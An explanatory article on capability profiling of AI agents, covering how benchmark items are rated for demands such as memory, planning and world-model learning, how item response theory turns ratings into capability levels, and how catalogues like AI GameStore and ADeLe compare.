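# Cognitive-capability profiles of AI agents: grouping benchmark tasks by the memory, planning, world-model learning and other capabilities they demand

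## From one benchmark score to a capability profile

Capability profiling evaluates an AI system by measuring each of its capabilities separately. Evaluators rate how much memory, planning, social understanding and so on each test question, game or other exercise requires. Then they run the system on all of the exercises and use its successes and failures to work out a score or level for each capability, which together form its capability profile. Most published evaluations instead report a single percentage, the share of exercises the system got right, and capability profiling is largely a response to the shortcomings of that percentage.

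### Items, benchmarks, agents and harnesses

An item is one test question, one game or any other unit that evaluators score separately. A benchmark is a collection of items for comparing systems. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, an item is a reported problem in a popular Python project. The system has to change the code and passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks.

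Sources differ on what "task" means. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, uses it for a single test of this kind. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole class of problems, so addition is a task and "3+5" is one instance of it. Using "task" for the class and "item" for the single test avoids confusion.

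A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. To repair software or play a game, it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), a program that gives the model information about its situation, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it outputs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by three procedures, which determine what input the model receives, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. The model and harness together form an agent.

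The harness that *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses to test models on 100 video games illustrates how much these procedures determine. Current models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the game pauses after every second of play. The model then receives a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and a scratchpad of its own notes, which serves as its memory. It returns an updated scratchpad and five short lists of key presses, one for each fifth of the coming second, and the game resumes. The episode ends after 120 such rounds, or two minutes of game time.

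A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness can change the score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, the model scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

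Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the same problem across 22 benchmarks. They used a reliability coefficient that runs from 0, where a ranking is pure noise, to 1, where it reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 depending on the benchmark. Adding more items of the same sort, even infinitely many, would raise the figure for models by at most about 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses.

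### Why a percentage does not carry over

Even with a fixed harness, a perfectly reliable score describes the agent only on the items in that benchmark. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the profiling method that Zhou and colleagues developed, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding tests and below 15% on demanding ones, even when all of them are labeled "reasoning". If a model scored 90% on easy items and 15% on hard ones, it would get 75% on a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, but 30% on one with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones.

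Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with results from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model. The model averaged 62% on about 3,800 items that mainly require knowledge of natural science. If the benchmark had included 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, the average would have fallen below 40% with no change in the model.

The average is also a poor guide to single items. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Someone who has only that figure must predict the same chance of success on an easy AIME problem as on a very hard one.

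None of this mattered much when evaluators tested a specialised program on the kind of input it would handle in use. A spam filter that catches 98% of a fair sample of last month's spam will probably do about as well next week. In a post advocating the method, the ADeLe Team argue that test results don't predict the performance of general-purpose models in this way, because people apply them to an expanding range of tasks that no benchmark could have sampled in advance.

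*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a high jumper to explain what kind of result would carry over. If the jumper reliably clears any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above that, anyone who knows the height of the next bar can predict the next jump. At three metres, for example, the jumper will fail. But a record of clearing 85% of all attempts could belong to a beginner who practises over low bars or a champion who attempts little below the world record. Without the heights of the bars, the percentage predicts next to nothing about the next jump.

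The comparison makes capability profiling look a little easier than it is, and Prunty and colleagues call it simplistic. A bar's height can be measured in metres, but someone has to judge how much planning a benchmark item requires. A jumper also faces one bar at a time, while most benchmark items demand several capabilities at once. Much of the technical work in the field deals with these complications.

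### One agent and two tasks

Four notions that everyday talk about AI runs together now need separating: task, performance, demand and capability. A small invented case will do, built on numbers that Zhou and colleagues use for illustration. An agent has level 1 in memory, 2 in planning, 4 in language and 2 in arithmetic. (The numbers are theirs; the names of the capabilities are added here to make the case concrete.)

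This agent gets two tasks. One is to schedule a building project in which many jobs must wait for others. This demands level 4 in planning, level 1 in language because the instructions are in plain words, and nothing else. The other is to summarise a short contract, which demands level 2 in language and nothing else.

| | Memory | Planning | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
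| Timetable demands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Summary demands | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent will probably fail at the timetable and succeed at the summary. Those results are its performance, which always depends on both the agent and the set of items. A task's demands would be the same for any other agent, and this agent's capabilities stay the same as it moves from contract to building site.

A profile thus gives a reason for its forecast. The agent fails the timetable task because its planning is two levels too low, and better language skills would not help. One can also ask what would happen if a new version of the agent reached level 4 in planning, or if the timetable were split into smaller tasks that need only level 2.

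The agent in this case has a poor memory, but neither task reveals it because neither requires memory. An evaluator could run ten thousand contract summaries and still learn nothing about the agent's memory or planning.

### Why people get by without profiles and AI systems do not

Employers assess applicants on experience, specialist skill and personality, where they differ. They rarely test whether an applicant can keep a short list in mind or follow a conversation. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can take such abilities for granted because adults share a foundation of basic perception, reasoning and communication.

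In people, ability at one task is often a guide to ability at others, but AI systems offer no such basis for inference. A language model may hold more factual knowledge than any human being and yet be unreliable at perceiving and acting in a cluttered visual scene, which most adults do without thinking. Researchers call such profiles "jagged". The main problem is that the weaknesses fall where people would not expect them. If a person can explain a legal doctrine, we can safely assume that they can remember what a colleague said five minutes ago. The same inference may fail for an AI system, and an organisation that relies on it can assign the system a task with a hidden demand that it does not meet.

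Prunty and colleagues conclude that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern can be more useful than a stronger one whose failures do not. If an agent fails whenever planning demands pass a certain level, its users can give those tasks to a person, but if it might fail on any task, they have to check all of its work.

The tests that psychologists use on people have two drawbacks for AI systems. They are small, and many of them, or close copies, have probably appeared in the models' training text. A model may therefore score well on a test of understanding other people's beliefs because the items resemble familiar examples, and may then do poorly in an unfamiliar situation. Ordinary AI benchmarks contain thousands of items, but their makers sort them under headings such as "programming" or "question answering" and seldom record what each item demands. Capability profiling tries to add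 this missing information to the large benchmarks.

### The logistic curve

A real agent does not succeed at everything up to its level and fail at everything beyond. It fails some easy items and passes some hard ones, so a profile needs a rule that turns levels into chances. The usual rule comes from item response theory, the branch of psychological measurement behind many standardised exams. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item:

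chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% when ability is one point above difficulty and about 88% when it is two points above. It falls by the same amounts below the midpoint, to about 27% at a difference of −1 and about 12% at −2. Plotted against difficulty, the chance of success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, quickly near the agent's level and slowly far from it. Some versions multiply the difference by a slope. When the slope is very steep, the curve becomes nearly a step, as with the high jumper who never misses below two metres.

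In capability profiling, the difficulty becomes the task's demand level for one capability, and the margin is the agent's level minus that demand. The agent in the example has a margin of −2 on planning for the timetable task, so its chance of success based on planning alone is about 12%. Raising its planning level from 2 to 4 would bring that to 50%. Its margin on language for the same task is +3, which gives a chance of about 95%. The formula for a single capability does not specify how to combine 12% and 95% into one forecast.

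The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. "Level 4 in planning" therefore means something only once someone has defined a level-4 demand. Standard item response theory estimates difficulty from test-takers' answers, so an item that most of them fail counts as hard. This works tolerably for people, whose abilities as a population change slowly. The ADeLe Team argues that it works badly for AI, because new models arrive every few months and shift the scale for every model. Capability profiling replaces the estimated difficulty with a rating made in advance from a written description of each level. The scale then no longer depends on which models are tested, but the quality of the ratings limits the quality of the profile.

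Zhou and colleagues put the Llama model's level in natural-science knowledge at 4.3, meaning that it has an even chance of success on items that demand 4.3, provided no other demand is higher. Adding many hard items to the benchmark lowers the model's average score from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each demand level doesn't change, so its level stays at 4.3.

### The steps of profiling

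Details differ a good deal from one project to the next, but the work falls into five steps.

1. Choose the capabilities. Researchers draw up a list, usually from psychology and earlier work on AI, and write a rubric for each entry that describes, with examples, what each demand level means.
2. Rate the items. People or a language model apply the rubrics to every item, usually on a scale from 0 (the item does not require the capability) to 5. An item's ratings on all capabilities make up its demand profile.
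3. Run the agent. It attempts the items under a fixed harness, and the evaluators record each result.
4. Combine the results. A formula or statistical model turns the item scores and demand ratings into one score or level per capability.
5. Interpret the profile. Evaluators compare it with the demands of new tasks, or use it to say why the agent failed at old ones.

Three systems carry out these steps differently. AI GameStore, from February 2026, has people rate 100 short video games on seven capabilities. For each capability, it averages each of seven AI models' scores, measured relative to human players, over the games that demand it. Zhou and colleagues released ADeLe as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 16,108 text items rated on 18 scales, and it estimates levels for 15 language models from how each model's success rate changes as demand rises.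 The workplace profiles that Prunty and colleagues published in August 2026 use 19,535 rated items and a statistical model that estimates eight capability levels together for each of six systems from Google and OpenAI.

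## Memory, planning, world-model learning and the other capabilities counted

Profiling starts with a list of capabilities, but published lists differ in what they include and in how they define the capabilities they seem to share. "Memory", for example, can mean recalling a card seen ten seconds ago or knowing the date of a battle, and an agent may be good at one and very poor at the other. Memory, planning and world-model learning need the most careful definitions because the models that Ying and colleagues tested in early 2026 did especially badly on games that require them.

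### Memory

In AI GameStore, memory means retrieving information from earlier frames of a game to choose a present or future action. A game requires no memory if everything the player needs is on the screen. An example that does require memory is a card game in which players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, because they must remember the positions of cards that are face down again.

This definition leaves out knowledge stored before the game began, such as the fact that ice is slippery. Psychologists call knowledge of facts semantic memory and the recollection of particular events episodic memory. A language model can have a large semantic memory from its training without remembering yesterday's conversation. Prunty and colleagues rate these two kinds of memory separately, along with procedural memory (how to perform a learned skill) and prospective memory (remembering to do something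 planned).

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divide memory differently, into working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. In their sample question for working memory, the system receives the list 10, 20, 30, appends 40 and reverses the result. For storage, it has to name a person it met yesterday. In one sample retrieval question, it has to answer that Napoleon had no South African campaign when asked for his key strategy in it. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, scored four out of ten for working memory, zero for storage and four for retrieval, a difference that a single memory score would have hidden.

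Reading a long prompt is different again, because a model that answers questions about a 300-page document in its prompt has the text available throughout and doesn't need to have stored anything. Developers exploit this by putting a project's history into the prompt at every call. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion", in which a strong working memory makes up for missing storage. They object that it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task accumulates days or weeks of material.

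Whether a game tests memory therefore depends partly on the harness. In AI GameStore, the model can use older information only if it wrote that information in its scratchpad. If a harness supplied every earlier screenshot, the same game would instead test how well the model searches a long prompt, but its memory rating would stay the same.

Memory also overlaps with learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's list of capabilities, defines learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as keeping it. By these definitions, a system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has a memory problem. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be hard to separate in tests. Any test of memory for new material has to begin with learning.

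### Planning

Ying and colleagues define planning as simulating many steps ahead and evaluating the outcomes. Their example is Water Sort, a puzzle in which the player pours coloured water between tubes until each tube holds a single colour. A careless early pour can block one needed later, so the player has to work out a sequence before starting. In Whack-a-Mole, thinking ahead brings no advantage because the player only has to hit whatever appears.

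Good reactions can look like planning. A chess player who has seen thousands of positions may find a strong move by recognising the pattern, without considering any replies. Burnell and colleagues describe planning as building and pruning a tree of possible decisions, which seems to exclude such a player. But they also want their categories to concern what a system accomplishes and not how it does so, and on that principle the move would count however the player found it. They face the same difficulty with reasoning, since they say automatic pattern matching would not normally count. Evaluators cannot easily exclude pattern matching while ignoring how a system reaches its answers. In practice, they can only make it less likely to succeed by using unfamiliar problems.

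Planning also differs from reasoning in general, since it means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal rather than drawing conclusions from premises. Burnell and colleagues list reasoning separately and put planning among the "executive functions", which regulate goal-directed behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as part of reasoning and give it one point out of a hundred.

One of their planning questions shows why the boundary is hard to maintain. A traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. (The stays add up to 16 because each of the two travel days counts for both cities.) The only direct flights connect London with the other two, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London must come second because there are no direct flights between the other two cities,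 and Bucharest must come last because of the friend, so two deductions are enough to work out the itinerary. With 15 cities and a complicated set of flights, a solver would probably have to try out routes and compare them, which is much closer to what Ying and colleagues mean by planning.

### World-model learning

A world model is an agent's understanding of how its environment works, which it uses to predict what an action will do. Ying and colleagues define world-model learning as inferring hidden game mechanics through active play when the game's description does not supply them. The agent must not already know the mechanics and must act to discover them.

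Many tests that seem to concern world models fail one or both conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues' collection includes the general-knowledge question "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?" A correct answer shows that the system has a model of bottles and concrete, but not that it could learn the rules of an unfamiliar place. Much physical reasoning also relies on prior knowledge. A player who adjusts the angle of a shot in Angry Birds uses a sense of gravity they already had before playing.

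Ying and colleagues put games like Outer Wilds at the top of their scale for world-model learning. In these games, the player has to devise experiments to work out physical laws. They took most of their categories from earlier lists but added world-model learning and spatial-temporal coordination to study behaviour in changing environments. The nearest equivalent in Hendrycks and colleagues' list is "adaptation", which uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. Adaptation is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 did not get that point.

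### A maze, a rule-changing puzzle and a familiar game

A maze in which the player sees only the immediate surroundings tests both memory and planning. Ying and colleagues use it as an example of an intermediate memory demand, because the player has to combine many partial views into a mental map. The player then has to plan a route across that map. If the whole maze were visible from the start, the task would still require planning but not memory.

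The capabilities a task demands also depend on the player's strategy. In a maze whose walls are all connected, someone who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the exit with almost no memory and no planning. This player would be slow and might run out of time in a two-minute game. Still, a demand rating is based on a particular way of solving the problem, and an agent that finds another way may succeed without the capability the item supposedly requires.

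Baba Is You is a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing word blocks to form or break short sentences. If a player breaks the sentence "wall is stop", for example, walls no longer block movement. Ying and colleagues use the game to illustrate world-model learning, since players have to discover that moving words changes the rules. Finishing a level also takes planning, because the player has to work out which sentences to build and in what order. An agent can score zero either because it never learns what the words do or because it learns this but plans badly.

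An agent might instead know the rules before it starts. The original Baba Is You appeared in 2019, and players have published many explanations and solutions. A model that learned from these pages doesn't need to discover anything, so for this model the game demands stored knowledge and planning. Ying and colleagues state that their ratings do not depend on any player, human or machine. This is hard to reconcile with their description of a very low demand for world-model learning, which refers to "highly familiar" environments, because familiarity depends on the player. The raters presumably had human players in mind, and a model's experience may be wider or narrower than a human player's.

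AI GameStore limits the problem by using newly written versions of games and keeping 90 of the 100 private. But the new versions keep the core mechanics of popular originals, so knowledge of the originals can still help. Altering the rules would be a stronger safeguard. Ying and colleagues had two students each invent such variants of 30 games, but did not test models on the variants.

### Three catalogues with rated items

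The table below compares the capabilities in AI GameStore with those in ADeLe and the workplace profiles. The matches are approximate because capabilities with similar names are often defined differently.

| | AI GameStore | ADeLe | Workplace profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory | None | Episodic, procedural, prospective and working memory |
| Stored knowledge | None | Everyday knowledge; formal, natural, applied and social sciences | Semantic memory |
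| Planning | Planning | None | Planning; mental simulation |
| Learning rules | World-model learning | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | None |
| Perception and attention | Visual processing | Attention and scan | Perception and pattern recognition; attention and inhibitory control |
| Space and objects | Spatial-temporal coordination; physical reasoning | Spatial and physical reasoning | Spatial reasoning and navigation; object permanence; functional perception |
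| Reasoning | None | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning | Causal reasoning |
| Other minds | Social reasoning | Mind modelling and social cognition | Theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy |
| Language | None | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression | Language |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | None | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns | Metacognition; cognitive flexibility |
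| Features of the item | None | Atypicality; volume | None |

ADeLe has no dimension called memory or planning. Its items are text questions that a model answers in one go, with the necessary material in the prompt, so the model has little opportunity to remember earlier events. Any planning the items require has to be counted under other dimensions, such as logical reasoning. An ADeLe profile therefore doesn't show whether an agent can keep track of a week-long project.

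ADeLe covers knowledge in detail, with five of its 18 dimensions devoted to areas of knowledge. Another 11 cover what Zhou and colleagues call "elemental" capabilities. The last two, atypicality and volume, are "extraneous", meaning that they make an item harder without belonging to any particular capability. Atypicality is how unusual an item is, and so how unlikely the model is to have met something similar in training. Volume represents the time a person would need for the item. Adding a hundred small numbers takes no more advanced arithmetic than adding three, but it gives a model many more chances to make a mistake. If evaluators ignored volume, they might attribute those mistakes to weak arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also consider a third extraneous factor, unguessability, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by luck.

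Prunty and colleagues chose their 18 capabilities to suit general workplace activity. Fifteen fall into four families: memory systems, executive control, object and space understanding, and social and communicative capabilities. The other three, mental simulation, metacognition and causal reasoning, are not assigned to a family because tasks of every kind draw on them.

The final workplace profiles contain only eight capabilities. Prunty and colleagues dropped prospective memory and attention and inhibitory control because the two language models that rated the items gave conflicting ratings for them. They then merged capabilities that tended to appear in the same items. They grouped planning with procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning as "action planning and simulation", and working memory with cognitive flexibility, metacognition and pattern recognition.

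Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities in each of these groups need not be similar. If almost every item that demands planning also demands spatial reasoning, the results can't show which of the two an agent lacks. Merging them is therefore sensible, but it means that a low score for "action planning and simulation" might come from an agent that plans well but reasons poorly about space.

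### Catalogues without rated items

Three other well-known catalogues describe capabilities but do not rate individual benchmark items by what they demand. Hendrycks and colleagues published one of them in October 2025 as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based the catalogue on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised.

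The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. More than a century of such results suggests a three-level hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering arbitrary pairs, at the bottom. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

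*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' list with an earlier version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory abilities and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. The resulting ten abilities, each worth ten points, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term storage, long-term retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and none in long-term storage. Both models are now old, and their scores are useful mainly for illustrating the method.

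The total score has attracted more criticism than the list of capabilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, welcomes the move away from single benchmarks but objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% on speed would get nine points even if it retained nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

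Basing the list on an established theory does not settle these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the theory provides categories that AI researchers cannot revise to suit themselves, but points out that they still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and treat memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws five domains from the same theory, moves memory and speed to a separate part of the evaluation and gives sensorimotor ability half of the generality score, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give the three kinds of memory 30 points and exclude motor skills.

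Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should measure it too.

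Burnell and colleagues propose to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The adults would have at least an upper secondary education, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of them it outperforms. This is mostly a plan so far. The profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google's accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, invited researchers to help build the missing evaluations in a hackathon.

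The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of AI capability indicators in June 2025. Experts decide which level AI systems have reached, and no formula derives the levels from test results. The ADeLe Team consider this less robust than working from a model's successes and failures, though they accept that it is simpler and may be useful to policymakers. Expert judgement can take in evidence that no benchmark covers, but a reader who doubts a level has no results on individual test items to check it against.

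### Do machines divide up as people do?

All of these catalogues borrow from the study of humans, to varying degrees. Zhou and colleagues also drew on research into animal cognition and on the categories that AI researchers use. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the borrowing by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Human categories are also practical because they come with decades of tested exercises, allow comparisons with people, and are easy for readers to understand. Zhou and colleagues mention this last advantage but warn that every such taxonomy is "culture-laden", since a concept like "executive functions" may fit some populations better than others.

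Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If everyone in a group has an ability, it explains none of the differences between their scores, so the analysis cannot detect it. The ADeLe Team raise this as an objection to applying factor analysis to AI models, but it also affects lists that come from human data. For example, practically all adults have object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, so comparing their test scores would never reveal it. An AI system might well lack it, and Prunty and colleagues include it in their list.

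Machines also have abilities with no close human counterpart. People take in text through sight or touch, whereas a language model receives it directly, as numbered chunks of characters. Burnell and colleagues list this "text perception" separately in their framework and link it to the trouble models have with spelling. They expect AI systems to develop further capabilities that do not fit their list.

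The disagreement has its clearest consequences for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human division between working memory and long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues argue that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms of the human brain and may not apply to AI, so evaluators should instead ask how well a system keeps track of information over time. If an agent saves a shopping list to a file and reads it back correctly a week later, it has remembered the list by Burnell and colleagues' standard, provided the file system is a built-in part of the agent. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more inclined to see the file as a workaround that hides the lack of real long-term storage.

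The two answers serve different purposes, so neither is simply a mistake. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent will buy the right groceries can ignore how it stores the list. The storage method matters when the task changes, for example if the agent has to learn a colleague's working habits over several months and nobody can say in advance which details belong in the file. Hendrycks and colleagues' distinction is useful if it predicts failures on tasks like this, which experiments would need to test.

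The ADeLe Team take a similar view of catalogues in general, having found that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers then build models that predict success from the ratings, test the predictions and keep the dimensions that help. On this view, researchers don't have to settle in advance whether planning is a kind of reasoning. The team criticize the catalogues of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Google DeepMind for lacking general scales of demand, which means researchers can't use them to predict success very accurately.

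This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that profiling must wait for a correct theory of machine intelligence, but it works less well for diagnosis. Two catalogues could predict an agent's results equally accurately even if its failures are classified as planning failures in one and spatial-reasoning failures in the other. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know which is right. Accurate predictions also can't reveal that a catalogue is missing a capability if no test item requires it. A catalogue without world-model learning may predict answers to written questions well, because these hardly ever require an agent to discover rules by acting. The omission would become visible only when someone put the agent into an unfamiliar game.

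## Rating how much of each capability a task demands

After listing the capabilities, researchers have to decide how much of each one every item demands. The quickest method is to tag items yes or no. Tolan and colleagues used a rubric to mark whether tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks needed a given capability. Zhou and colleagues built on this work but replaced the tags with levels from 0 to 5, and AI GameStore and the workplace profiles follow them.

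### What yes/no tags leave out

Most items need at least a little of most capabilities, so yes/no tags often fail to distinguish them. In Prunty and colleagues' item set, every item demands some language, 99% demand semantic memory and 94% demand action planning and simulation. An evaluator using yes/no tags would therefore have no items without language demands to compare with the rest. Rating demands by level helps only somewhat, since 97% of the items are at level 1 or 2 for language.

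Tags also hide the point at which an agent starts to fail. Suppose an evaluator tests memory with two games: a card game in which players look for pairs, and a role-playing game whose puzzles depend on something the player read hours earlier. An agent that wins only the card game scores 50% on "memory", and so does an agent that wins only the role-playing game. Rating how much memory each game demands would distinguish the two results. The first agent can probably remember things for seconds but not for hours. The second can evidently remember things for hours, so it must have lost the card game for some other reason.

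The label "reasoning" on a benchmark works much like a yes/no tag, so it can cover tasks that demand different amounts of reasoning. For example, it applies to both the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. When Zhou and colleagues had the problems rated, the easy ones mostly demanded reasoning at around level 3, while many more of the hard ones were at level 4. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small DeepSeek model from early 2025, scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part.

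### The AI GameStore rubrics

The table paraphrases the three rubrics that matter most for the results of Ying and colleagues, with an example for each level.

| Level | Memory | Planning | World-model learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything the player needs is on the screen (clicking when a light turns green) | Thinking ahead brings no advantage (Whack-a-Mole) | The player knows all the rules or can see them at once (noughts and crosses) |
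| 1 | Something from a moment ago helps but is not critical (which way the character was walking) | The player has to think one step ahead (avoiding a slow projectile) | The setting is very familiar and takes minimal trial and error (a simple maze with coloured exits) |
| 2 | The player has to remember several things for a few seconds (finding pairs of cards) | The player needs a straight sequence of two or three steps (setting up one jump in draughts) | A few new rules come to light in casual play (a type of button that unlocks doors) |
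| 3 | The player has to combine information over a longer time (a maze that shows only the immediate surroundings) | The player has to look several steps ahead and compare a few outcomes (Water Sort, a medium Sudoku) | The player has to find hidden rules by trial and error, within a limited range of possibilities (a door that opens in an unusual way) |
| 4 | The player has to track several types of information for a long time (resources and enemy positions in a strategy game) | The player has to search deeply through branching possibilities, often against an opponent (high-level chess or Go) | The whole system is new and takes deliberate exploration (complex crafting recipes without a manual) |
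| 5 | The player has to retain and connect a vast amount of varied information (a role-playing game in which events from hours ago affect a decision) | The player has to balance several goals under uncertainty (economy, war and diplomacy in a grand strategy game) | The world is new and may defy intuition, so the player has to design experiments (Outer Wilds) |

Each of these scales combines several features that increase together. Between levels 2 and 5 of the memory scale, the player has to remember more information, of more types, for longer. A game that requires remembering a single number for an hour has no obvious place on the scale, because it is high on duration and low on everything else. The planning scale has the same problem near the top, where level 4 concerns search depth and level 5 adds competing goals and chance. Raters have to decide for themselves which feature counts most.

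The games themselves also cannot reach the top of the memory scale. The example for the top level involves information from hours earlier, but an episode in AI GameStore lasts two minutes. The games' average rating for memory is only 0.20, compared with 0.52 for world-model learning, 0.95 for planning and 2.23 for visual processing. A memory average of 0.20 over 100 games adds up to about 20 points, so at most about 20 of the games can demand any memory.

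### Rating an invented game

An invented game, Dark Cellar, illustrates what raters have to do. The player looks down on a cellar but can see only the squares next to the character. Three coloured keys lie somewhere in the dark. Each opens a chest of the same colour, and the character can carry only one key at a time. Crates block some corridors. A crate slides in a straight line when pushed until it hits something, and the character can't pull it back, so a careless push can put a key out of reach for good. A watchman walks back and forth along one corridor and sends the character back to the start if they meet. Nothing moves until the player does. The instructions explain all of this, but not that stepping on a blue tile opens every closed door and closes every open one.

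Four of the seven ratings are fairly easy. Spatial-temporal coordination gets 0 because the player has unlimited time for each move. Visual processing gets 2 because the player only has to tell a few colours and shapes apart. Level 3 would mean matching many objects by precise properties, as in Candy Crush. Physical reasoning also gets 2. The crates move in straight lines, so the player doesn't have to predict curved paths as they would in Angry Birds. Social reasoning gets 1. Noticing the watchman helps, but he follows a fixed route, so the player needn't consider what he wants or believes. If he went to investigate noises, the player would have to learn what attracts him, and the rating would rise to 2.

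Memory gets a 3 because the rubric's example for that level is a maze that shows only the immediate surroundings. The player also has to remember where the chests are, but this is part of the same mental map. Planning also gets a 3, because the player has to think several pushes ahead and compare a few outcomes, much as in Water Sort, but has no opponent whose replies would require a deeper search.

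Two careful raters could easily differ on world-model learning. One might give it a 2 because a blue tile is a type of button that unlocks doors, which is the rubric's example for that level. The other might give it a 3 because the doors are usually out of sight when they change, so a player who finds a corridor closed may suspect the watchman or the crates before the tile.

Both raters have read the rubric correctly, but they disagree about how players will come across the rule, which depends on details such as how close the first blue tile is to a door. Watching a few people play would probably settle this faster than rereading the rubric. The rating also determines whether Dark Cellar is included when an evaluator averages an agent's scores over all games that demand at least level 3 in world-model learning.

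### What a level means

The AI GameStore rubrics do little more than put games in order. Level 4 is more demanding than level 3, but nothing in the descriptions ensures that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, or that a 4 is twice as demanding as a 2. ADeLe and the workplace profiles each give their numbers a more definite meaning, in different ways.

Zhou and colleagues tie level *l* to random samples of 10^*l* people. At least 95% of such samples should contain someone who gets the item right, so level 1 concerns groups of ten people and level 4 concerns groups of 10,000. If a share *p* of all people can solve an item, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one of them is:

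chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to reach 95%, about 26% of people must be able to solve an item at level 1. The share falls to 3% at level 2, then drops tenfold with each further level, reaching 0.003% at level 5. People who can solve a level 4 item would then be equally rare on every scale, and Zhou and colleagues claim that their scales are comparable with one another.

The written rubrics don't always fit this rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to realise that Sally will look in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. But most children pass it by about age five, so the rule about samples of people would put its demand for understanding other minds at or near level 0.

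The knowledge scales raise a similar doubt. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains that most of these scales run from elementary school at level 1 through high school at level 3 to graduate study at level 5. Far more than three people in a thousand have a high-school knowledge of science, though many of them can still get a hard question wrong. Romero and colleagues have since tried to tie the levels to results from human test-takers. The post uses some of the same data but concludes that extrapolating to the world's population is "too fragile for now".

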